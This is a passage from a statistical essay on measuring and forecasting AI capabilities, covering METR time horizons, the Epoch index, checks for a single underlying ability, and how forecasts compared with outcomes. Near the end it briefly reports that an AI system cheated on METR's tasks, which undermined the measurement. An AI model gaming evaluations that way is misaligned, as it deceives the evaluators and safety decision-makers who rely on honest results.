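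Information from outside the AI runs can help. Barry used repeated human attempts at the same tasks to estimate the size of the noise, then applied a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). He added more noise to the human times, refitted the curves and measured how the horizon changed. If $\lambda$ is the amount of added noise relative to the noise already present, he assumed

$$\frac{h_\lambda}{h_0} = e^{c\lambda}$$

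and set $\lambda = -1$ to estimate the horizon with no noise at all. For Opus 4.6 this gives 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published figure, which implies that $c$ is about 0.45. The shared-slope curve changes by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. Much of the disagreement between curves therefore disappears after the adjustment.

The adjustment is very uncertain because it extrapolates from data with added noise to data with less noise than anyone has. In Barry's simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. He couldn't rule out a true correction of zero to 60%. A cruder approach, capping every task at 8 hours, lowers recent horizons by 10–15%.

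Other errors in the human times have the opposite effect. METR leaves out failed human attempts because, according to Kwa, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting a failure after several hours as evidence that the task takes longer would raise the recorded times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. Accounting for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

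The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, because an error that multiplies all human times by the same factor does not affect the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would affect it, and could arise if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### The choice of tasks

The choice of tasks affects the horizon more than most modelling decisions do. About 15% of METR's suite is public. When Barry removed those tasks, most AIs' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the fall came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public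 tasks, and Barry suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can matter.

METR's bootstrap includes this kind of sampling uncertainty. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Opus 4.6's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains every alternative estimate above. But the bootstrap only redraws tasks METR already has. If the suite lacks a kind of work, every redrawn suite and every simulated data set in a predictive check will lack it too.

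Evidence from other kinds of work suggests that the gaps are large. Kwa reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. METR's suite also consists of tasks that a program can score, and developers train AIs extensively on tasks of that type. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. When METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

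*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google report from work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison shows that a horizon can depend heavily on whose tasks it describes, but the gap doesn't measure the bias in METR's suite, because part of it could come from the extrapolation or from different ways of defining a task and judging success.

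Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line for tasks that take humans more than 30 hours. A second plateau there would distort the estimated time horizons of the strongest AIs, as the first one distorted those of GPT-4-era AIs. Their plot of difficulty against human time could show such a plateau, but only after METR has run AIs on enough tasks of that length.

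## Whether one capability number per AI fits the benchmark data

METR's time horizons mostly describe software work. Broader forecasts of AI progress often extrapolate an index that combines many benchmarks into one number per AI. Such a number makes sense only if results on different benchmarks mostly reflect one underlying ability.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues to regularly updated data and reports the results on a different scale. The method uses the S-shaped item response formula introduced earlier, with one capability per AI and a difficulty and slope per benchmark. It chooses these parameters by minimising the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values. With WinoGrande's difficulty and slope fixed, there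 are 253 free parameters to fit to 1,324 scores. Ho and colleagues drop AIs with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because two benchmarks can be compared only through AIs that link them. On average, the remaining AIs have scores on only about seven of the 38 benchmarks.

Because the index uses whole-benchmark averages, it can include benchmarks with no published question-level results. But it also depends on how questions are grouped, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double that benchmark's influence.

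On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average $R^2$ between predicted and actual scores is 0.81. Ho and colleagues also replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The S-shaped curve's BIC is better by 18, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 9,000. In cross-validation the two do about equally well, with a typical error of 10 percentage points. Neither comparison tests the assumption of a single ability, because both models share it.

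The pattern of errors casts doubt on that assumption. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini AIs tended to score higher than predicted and several Claude AIs scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that developers specialise. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of much the same data, which found a second component he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

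### Why total scores can hide a second ability

Suppose a test has two coding tasks and two vision tasks. Half of all AIs are good at coding, half are good at vision, and the two abilities are unrelated. An AI passes a task 75% of the time if it is good at that kind of work and 25% of the time otherwise.

A model with one ability number per AI can reproduce these results well. In this model, eight ninths of AIs have a 50% chance of solving each task, one eighteenth have a 93% chance, and one eighteenth have a 7% chance.

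| Feature of the data | Two unrelated abilities | One ability |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on each task | 50% | 50% |
| Share of AIs passing 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 tasks | 10%, 23%, 34%, 23%, 10% | 10%, 23%, 34%, 23%, 10% |
| Odds ratio for two tasks of the same kind | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Odds ratio for a coding task and a vision task | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The pass rates and total scores match exactly, so no amount of data would let a check on either one reject the one-ability model. The difference lies in which tasks the same AI passes. The odds ratio measures this for a pair of tasks:

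$$\text{OR} = \frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}}$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of AIs that pass both tasks, $n_{00}$ the number that fail both, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers that pass only one. A ratio of 1 means that passing one task is unrelated to passing the other.

*Posterior Predictive Model Checking for Multidimensionality in Item Response Theory* (Levy, 2006) explains that a missing ability breaks the model's assumption that results on different items are independent once ability is known. A posterior predictive check can test this assumption by comparing the odds ratio for each pair of items with ratios from simulated data. In the example, results from 1,000 AIs would put the odds ratio for the two coding tasks about five standard errors above the one-ability model's prediction. With 100 AIs, the gap would be less than two standard errors.

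*Posterior Predictive Assessment of Item Response Theory Models* (Sinharay, Johnson and Stern, 2006) applied such checks to exam data at a time when psychometrics had no generally accepted way to test these models. An earlier paper, *Simulation Studies Applying Posterior Predictive Model Checking for Assessing Fit* (Sinharay and Johnson, 2003), found that odds ratios were powerful at detecting several kinds of misfit. It also found the distribution of total scores useful, but the example shows that this distribution can miss a second ability completely.

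The pattern of failures also helps to identify what is wrong with the model. High ratios for pairs of tasks within coding and within vision, with low ratios for pairs across the two, suggest a second ability. A high ratio for only one pair could mean that those two tasks share content. A ratio clearly below 1 is stronger evidence against a single ability, because it rules out every one-ability model in which more capable AIs do better on both tasks.

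Benchmark scores are percentages, so the equivalent check for Epoch's index would correlate the errors on pairs of benchmarks. *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)* uses a similar statistic for a human reasoning test, the average absolute correlation between items after accounting for ability. Many of the 703 pairs among the 38 benchmarks have few AIs in common, so individual correlations would be noisy. Pooling pairs of coding benchmarks, or pairs of one coding and one vision benchmark, would give a more useful check.

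### One factor or several

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything beyond general ability. Zhu used a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Ninety-six configurations, each an AI at a particular reasoning setting, had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Four of these benchmarks were "economic", including a test of banking tasks and GDPval, which compares the quality of professional work. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis.

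The structural test used factor analysis, which explains the correlations between benchmarks by a few shared factors. To choose the number of factors, Zhu compared the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix with those of random, uncorrelated data. Each eigenvalue measures how much variation one dimension accounts for, and with twelve benchmarks they add up to 12. The largest was 9.53, above the random-data threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so this method gave one factor. Choosing by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead gave four factors.

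For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on scores scaled to have a variance of 1. The three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks, so the additional structure was not specific to economic work.

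Zhu attributes the disagreement to the tests' different standards. One requires a new factor to account for a lot of variation, while the other can be passed with only slightly better predictions. The comparison with random data probably matters too, because random data have no general factor, whereas in the real data that factor accounts for 9.53 of the 12 units. A second dimension would have to account for nearly two thirds of the remaining 2.47 to reach the threshold.

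A predictive check would instead simulate data from a fitted one-factor model. If all twelve benchmarks were equally correlated, the second eigenvalue in those simulations would rarely exceed about 0.4, less than half the observed 0.91. A benchmark weakly correlated with the others could raise the simulated eigenvalue, so a proper check would need the fitted correlations. The one-factor model could still easily fail this check after passing Zhu's structural test.

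Extra factors could improve predictions even if a single ability explains the scores. On a very hard benchmark, most AIs score near zero and only the strongest do much better, so scores follow a curve when plotted against general ability. Extra factors can help a linear formula imitate that curve. In Zhu's three-factor solution, adjusted for release date, the third factor is most closely tied to CritPt, Humanity's Last Exam and the banking test, all of which have scores bunched near the bottom. Predictions also improved most for the banking test.

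The advantage of three factors reversed when Zhu used random forests and gradient boosting, which can fit curved relationships, although both predicted less accurately than the linear methods. Epoch's S-shaped formula already allows for curvature, so Zhu's result is good evidence against a plain average of benchmark scores but weaker evidence that Epoch's index needs a second ability.

Progress over time also makes separate abilities more correlated. If newer AIs are better at both coding and vision, the two will be correlated even if they are unrelated among AIs released in the same month. In the study, removing a linear trend in release date reduced the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, which is too wide to determine how much of the general factor comes from release dates.

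### Counting upsets between stronger and weaker AIs

If one ability explains performance, a stronger AI should seldom fail where a weaker one passes. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, counted these cases, which they call inversions, on 25 benchmarks. They ranked the AIs by overall success and compared each pair on every question. The share of comparisons in which the stronger AI did worse ranged from 4% on AIME24, a mathematics competition, to 26% on MedQA, a set of medical questions. The share in which an AI did worse on an easier question than on a harder one ranged from 6% to 29%. Both shares were below the paper's 30% threshold on every benchmark.

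A fixed threshold on the number of inversions is a poor test because the expected number depends on which AIs are compared. Suppose two AIs attempt a question once each, with success probabilities of 60% and 50%. The weaker one does better 20% of the time, or 40% of the time if ties are excluded, even though one ability number per AI is the correct model. If the probabilities are 95% and 5%, the weaker one does better only 0.25% of the time.

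For most benchmarks, Sun and colleagues deliberately chose 12 AIs of very different strengths, with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters. This range helps to estimate difficulty but also makes inversions rarer. They could instead compare the observed inversion rate with rates in data simulated from the fitted model. This would need little extra computing because they had already drawn posterior samples for every benchmark.

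They also compared the one-ability model with more flexible ones. A single slope for all questions had the better BIC on 21 of the 25 benchmarks. On the other four, a separate slope for each question had the better BIC, but that model was hard to fit with the sampling software. Of 30 fits with two or three abilities on the smaller benchmarks, 28 failed the usual convergence test.

Sun and colleagues reasonably conclude that the one-ability model gives the most stable difficulty estimates, but the failed fits are not evidence that there is only one ability. In a model with two abilities, swapping their labels leaves the predictions unchanged, so different runs of the sampler can settle on different labels and appear to disagree. Twelve AIs also provide little information about how two abilities vary.

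### Comparing models across languages

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compares three item response models on translated benchmarks. The one-parameter model gives each question a difficulty, the two-parameter model adds a slope, and the three-parameter model adds a minimum success rate to allow for guessing. The comparison used about 100 AIs, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, tested on grade-school mathematics in 11 languages (MGSM) and general knowledge in seven (Global MMLU).

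They measured how well each model fits the data, then used each model's estimates to select the most informative half of the questions. For AIs left out of the fitting, they compared the ranking on the selected half with the ranking on the full test.

| Model | Average log loss on fitted MMLU data (lower is better) | Rank correlation, MMLU | Rank correlation, MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | 0.180 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
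| Two-parameter | 0.127 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Three-parameter | 0.124 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Random selection | n/a | about 0.70 | about 0.96 |

The three-parameter model fits the MMLU data best but is the worst at selecting questions, doing no better than chance. The one-parameter model's success at selecting questions doesn't show that it describes the data well. When Dhar and colleagues selected questions in one language to rank AIs in another, a simple method based on average accuracy did about as well. All three models also give each AI a single ability within each test, so comparing the models cannot show whether one ability is enough.

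Another part of the study comes closer to a model check. After allowing for overall differences between languages, 48% of the mathematics questions and 32% of the MMLU questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. For Swahili MMLU, the figure was 69%. A model that gave each question the same difficulty in every language would therefore be badly wrong, even if it scored best among the candidate models.

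### When a model that fails is good enough

Corrêa and colleagues describe posterior predictive checks as a way to assess whether a model is useful, since they already knew that the assumption they were testing was false. The same applies to Epoch's index, because with enough data, a check on pairs of benchmarks would almost certainly reject the assumption that one ability number describes each AI. The size of the misfit therefore matters more than whether there is one.

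Psychometricians call a test "essentially unidimensional" if one ability dominates and the others have little effect. *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) checks for this using the covariances between pairs of items that remain after accounting for ability. To count as essentially unidimensional, a test must score below 0.20 on DETECT, one summary of these covariances. Using the same cut-off makes different tests easier to compare, but whether the remaining covariances matter depends on the claim being made.

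One number per AI may well be enough to measure the general pace of progress. Ho and colleagues refitted their model 100 times, leaving out some benchmarks at random each time. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. A developer's specialism in coding can distort the scores of its own AIs without changing the long-run trend much. This test cannot detect a bias shared by the whole collection of benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think the collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

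The index also predicts results it was not built from. Its $R^2$ with the logarithm of METR's time horizons is 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. A difference of 0.2 units in the index corresponds to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, according to the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted.

That is also about the gap between the first and tenth AIs in their ranking, so the index is much less suitable for choosing between leading AIs. They found that capability estimates were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers publicise than on others. The difference was not statistically significant, but an error of that size could easily change the order of the top ten. For a buyer who needs an AI for coding, coding benchmarks are a better guide than the index, even if the index predicts most scores well.

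A single capability number is least adequate for deciding whether an AI needs stronger safeguards. Two AIs with the same number could differ greatly in their ability to find security flaws. Even if the number predicts scores well on average across 38 benchmarks, it could predict that ability badly for either AI, so the developer would need to test it directly.

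## Whether either method can warn that a forecast is wrong

Since early 2025, people have forecast AI progress by extending the trend in METR's time horizons, and enough later measurements now exist to test some of these forecasts.

### Four trends that agree about the past

In February 2026, an independent analyst posted a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results that fitted task difficulties, AI abilities and the trend in ability by release date in one item response model. Each AI's ability could lie above or below the trend. The analyst tried four shapes for the trend, using data that ended with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

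| Trend in ability | Doubling time of the horizon | Forecast for a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Stays the same | AIs reach it |
| Quadratic | Gets shorter | AIs reach it sooner |
| Power law | Gets shorter, when fitted to these data | AIs reach it sooner |
| Saturating | Gets longer and longer | AIs almost never reach it |

The leave-one-out log scores of the four shapes differed by at most about 6 points, and all four had a Brier score of about 0.067. A METR researcher expected that results from older AIs, back to 2019, would count against some of the shapes. When the analyst added those results, the largest difference in log score instead shrank to about 3 points.

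The near-tie arises partly because leave-one-out usually removes one result at a time. The AI still has results on many other tasks, which determine the estimate of its ability almost completely, so the trend has little influence on the prediction. The analyst would have to leave out whole AIs to compare trends, and every AI released after some date to compare forecasts.

The analyst also questioned METR's 80% horizons. An AI might have an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task of average difficulty, but only 40% on the hardest third of one-hour tasks and 95% on the easiest third. It would then succeed on 72% of one-hour tasks overall, so its 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task would be less than an hour. The analyst estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic system from February 2025, had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen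 tasks. METR had published an estimate of about 15 minutes.

METR staff replied that their curve is fitted to easy and hard tasks of the same length together, so it already comes close to describing a randomly chosen task. The analyst accepted this, but the two sides still disagreed about how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR suggested that errors in the estimated human times had inflated the analyst's estimate of this difference. The statistician had also built a Bayesian model whose 80% horizons were about twice METR's.

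This dispute affects forecasts less than the shape of the trend does. The gap between 0.8 and 21 minutes is 4.7 doublings, or about 19 months if horizons double every four months. Switching from the straight-line trend to the saturating one changes the forecast from a date to "almost never".

### A sigmoid with an enormous Bayes factor

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a slowdown is as consistent with METR's data as exponential growth. They took the horizons of 15 leading AIs, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a sigmoid:

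$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

Here $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling on the horizon. Growth in minutes per month is fastest at the inflection point, where the horizon is half the ceiling. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27.4, against 339.9 for METR's exponential curve. Ge and colleagues didn't turn these figures into a Bayes factor, but BIC gives a rough one for illustration. If the errors are normal with the same variance for every AI, the Bayes factor for the sigmoid is approximately

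$$B \approx \left(\frac{339.9}{27.4}\right)^{15/2} \times 15^{-1/2} \approx 4 \times 10^{7}$$

The last factor is the penalty for the sigmoid's third parameter. On Jeffreys' scale, anything over 100 is decisive.

This calculation favours the sigmoid. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of 2 seconds on a 2-second horizon counted as much as an error of 2 hours on a 2-hour one. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid by minimising squared errors in minutes, which gives almost all the weight to the most recent AIs, and then judged both curves by that measure. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

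The Bayes factor calculation assumes the same typical error for every AI, and a predictive check shows that this assumption is wrong. The sigmoid's mean squared error of 27.4 corresponds to a typical error of about 5 minutes, but METR's original horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were 2, 9 and 36 seconds. The sigmoid is close to zero at these AIs' release dates, so about half their simulated horizons would be negative. The chance that all three fall between 0 and 36 seconds is about 1 in 10,000. The exponential curve fails the check by more, because its constant error would be about 18 minutes. The Bayes factor of 40 million therefore compares two models that both fail badly.

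The past data also gave reason to doubt the sigmoid itself. A sigmoid's doubling time rises from the start and is twice its initial value by the inflection point, but METR's doubling times fell. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put them at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. An analyst could have checked for this mismatch without waiting for a new AI, by simulating horizons from the sigmoid, with errors proportional to the horizon, and comparing early and late doubling times.

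New AIs soon showed that the sigmoid forecast was wrong. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR had measured horizons of 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The sigmoid must therefore pass near 100 minutes in early June, which puts its ceiling at roughly 200 minutes (3.3 hours). In December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart, with a horizon of about five hours. The 15 AIs in the paper did not include it. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, is well above the ceiling.

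Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate model, in which an AI's horizon is the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. The fit put the inflection point of the base ability in November 2024 and that of the boost in June 2026. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Extending METR's seven-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of about five hours in July 2026, less than half what METR had already measured for Opus 4.6.

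They say they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and the failure of their own curves doesn't refute that. Their data could not rule out a sigmoid with a later inflection point.

### Why past data cannot test an extrapolation

A sigmoid is almost exactly exponential far to the left of its inflection point, because $\sigma(x) \approx e^x$ when $x$ is very negative. Suppose an exponential trend doubles every seven months and is at 12 hours today, and a sigmoid with the same early growth has its inflection point 14 months from now.

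| Date | Exponential | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 28 months ago | 45 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 14 months ago | 3 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Today | 12 hours | 9.6 hours |
| In 14 months | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| In 28 months | 192 hours | 38 hours |
| In 42 months | 768 hours | 45 hours |

The two forecasts differ by 20% today and will differ by a factor of five in 28 months. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of 2 in both directions, so a predictive check on past horizons would pass both curves. A Bayes factor would be close to 1 apart from the effect of the prior for the sigmoid's ceiling, much as the test for curvature depended on the prior for $k$.

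The height of the ceiling is just as hard to estimate, because multiplying it by ten and moving the inflection point 23 months later leaves the early part of the curve unchanged. METR rejects logistic trends for this reason, noting that small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. That is a good reason not to believe any particular ceiling. METR also says it has seen no sign of growth slowing, but the table shows that growth could be 14 months from its inflection point with hardly any sign of slowing.

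Evidence about what causes progress can help when the curve alone can't show whether a forecast is wrong. Ge and colleagues argue that progress comes from a series of technologies whose effects multiply, each following a sigmoid. They prove that a product of $k$ such curves, with evenly spaced inflection points, grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last one. In between, the growth rate on a log scale falls by about $1/k$ of its initial value at each inflection point. Growth can continue if new technologies keep arriving, so they think the forecast depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning. They leave that question to people who know the field.

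*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, also bases its forecast on causes. It attributes the recent speed-up to rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which an AI practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Once that stage uses a sizeable share of all computing power, it can no longer grow faster than the total, so the post predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. This had not happened by November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

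### Predicting later AIs from earlier ones

The direct test of a forecasting method is to fit it to AIs released before a cut-off date, predict the later ones, and compare. Statisticians call this leave-future-out validation. If $h_1, \dots, h_c$ are the horizons known at the cut-off, the score for the next $m$ AIs is

$$\log p(h_{c+1}, \dots, h_{c+m} \mid h_1, \dots, h_c)$$

The analyst repeats this for several cut-off dates. The analyst can also use the same simulations for a holdout test, by checking whether the later horizons fall inside the range the fitted trend allows.

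In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed the prequential approach, which judges forecasters only on the predictions they actually issued, in sequence, and on what then happened. When the AIs are ordered by release date, the log marginal likelihood scores a trend in this way, because it is the sum of the log probabilities the trend assigns to each AI's result given the results of earlier AIs. A Bayes factor between two trends therefore already compares their forecasting records, but only for forecasts one AI ahead.

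Suppose two trends start from the same time horizon today, but one doubles every seven months and the other every four. For an AI released two months from now, their predictions differ by 16%, which is hard to detect from one AI's measured horizon. For an AI released two years from now, they differ by a factor of six. An evaluator who needs a two-year forecast should therefore score two-year forecasts, even though far fewer outcomes are available to score them against.

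**From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6.** When Kwa and colleagues published their doubling time of about seven months in March 2025, the leading AI was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes. Extending the trend by a year gives

$$59 \times 2^{12/7} \approx 194 \text{ minutes}$$

or about 3.2 hours. METR's measurement for Opus 4.6, released about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 11 hours 59 minutes, 3.7 times as long. The published interval for the doubling time gives a range of only 2.8 to 4.5 hours.

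A proper check also has to allow for error in the new measurement and for differences between individual AIs. Suppose AIs scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 1.2 doublings below the estimate, which suggests a measurement error of about 0.6 doublings in that direction. Combining these with the uncertainty in the slope gives a total standard deviation of about 0.8 doublings. The forecast was too low by 1.9 doublings, or a factor of 3.7. If the model were right, the chance of a miss that large in that direction would be about 1%. That is a clear warning, though weaker than the factor of 3.7 might suggest. Picking out the AI with the longest horizon also overstates the evidence a little.

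Between the two measurements, METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer in its suite and moved its tests to different software. When METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 earlier horizons on the new suite, most stayed within their old confidence intervals, so these changes probably don't account for a factor of 3.7. The choice of success curve or tasks doesn't account for it either, since the lowest alternative estimate for Opus 4.6 in Barry's analysis, 7 hours 11 minutes, is still 2.2 times the forecast. An error that multiplied all human times by the same factor would cancel out. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found ends at 30 minutes, below both horizons.

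The miss is evidence against the forecast's growth rate but provides little evidence about the shape of the trend. An exponential that doubled every 3.3 months over that year would have matched the result exactly. So would a trend that speeds up continuously or one with a single jump at Opus 4.6, and the three imply very different horizons for 2028.

Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on their capability index. They fitted the trend to data up to September 2024, extended it, and found that it underestimated later progress. Their index combines many benchmarks and doesn't use human completion times, so a peculiarity of METR's tasks is unlikely to explain the underestimate.

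Smaller misses had appeared earlier. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares four AIs released in 2025 (o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) with METR's trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. All four were one to three months ahead of the trend, which means their horizons were only 10% to 35% longer than predicted. A lead of that size is unremarkable for one AI, but if AIs fell above and below the trend independently and equally often, four in a row would be above it one time in 16. Opus 4.6 was about 13 months ahead of the same trend, measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A running check would therefore have given a faint warning during 2025 and a strong one in February 2026.

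### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts of faster growth had failures too. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, described AIs automating AI research within a few years. In one version of its trend, the doubling time steadily shortened.

| Forecast | Prediction | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress in 2025 | About 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating trend | 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025 | 25 minutes in August 2025; about 71 minutes in February 2026 |
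| METR's seven-month doubling | About 3.2 hours in February 2026 | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| The sigmoid | Never above roughly 200 minutes | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About a working week by November 2026 |

The forecast in the top row is ryan_greenblatt's August 2025 figure for what the arguments for very fast progress might have implied by then. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. That was reasonable on the evidence, but the leading horizon then rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 12 hours in six months, doubling every two and a half months. The fast forecast's failure in August did not indicate that the slow forecast would soon fail too.

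Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because recent growth might be faster. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to Faisal, it found that leading AIs such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the outcome is near the top of her January range and below her March guess. The tasks had changed again by then, and she made both forecasts for the earlier kind, so the comparison can't show which forecast was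 better.

Her January forecast shows why it is useful to publish probabilities. Many forecasts like it can be scored together, and about a fifth of the outcomes should fall above the stated 80th percentile. A single trend line with no range can't be checked this way, however large its miss, because it comes with no probabilities to compare with the outcomes.

A forecast can also be right about METR's kind of task and wrong about the work that people care about. Naam extended METR's trend using the capability index and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading AIs on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for research work inside the company (an implied 12 minutes or so) and 177 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. This slower growth is better evidence against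 the forecast than the ratios alone, because differences in how the companies define tasks could explain a constant gap but don't easily explain a widening one.

### When the measurements reach their limit

A forecast can be compared with its outcome only if the outcome can be measured. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and announced that its measurements are not reliable above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's time horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

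A result of "at least 16 hours" can show that a forecast was too low, as with METR's seven-month doubling trend, which gives about four hours for that spring. But it is much weaker evidence for choosing between forecasts above 16 hours. Suppose one trend predicts 20 hours for the next AI and another predicts 200, each with a standard deviation of one doubling. If METR could measure exactly and found 200 hours, that result would favour the higher forecast by about 250 to 1. If METR can report only "at least 16 hours", that result has a probability of 63% under the lower forecast and nearly 100% under the higher one, so it favours the higher forecast by only 1.6 to 1.

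The limit could also hide a slowdown. If horizons stopped growing at 30 hours, every new AI would still be reported as "at least 16 hours", just as it would if exponential growth continued. Leaving these AIs out of the fit would mean extending a trend from older data, while entering them as exactly 16 hours would make growth appear to level off even if it hadn't.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and the November update added some. But each new suite makes results harder to compare with forecasts made on the old one, unless METR tests enough AIs on both. Cheating creates a different difficulty. In June 2026, METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on tasks. A predictive check cannot detect cheating if passes gained that way look like ordinary passes in the data.

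### Safety thresholds based on a change in trend

Some safety decisions depend on noticing that progress has sped up. The main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AIs do the research that produces more capable AIs. Naam reports that Anthropic expects to soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles its pace of progress. To tell whether the pace has doubled, an evaluator needs separate trends for the periods before and after the change.

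METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempted this with access to internal information. Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of double the earlier pace is in the middle of that range. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't refit the trend using all the evidence.

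They can still fit other curves to the published chart. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew it and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos AIs, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the points well. METR's assessment had argued against a jump with no change in the growth rate. The recent trend on the chart is 29 points a year. If that is double the earlier rate, dprkay's version implies about 24 points a year from now on, which is faster than before but less than double.

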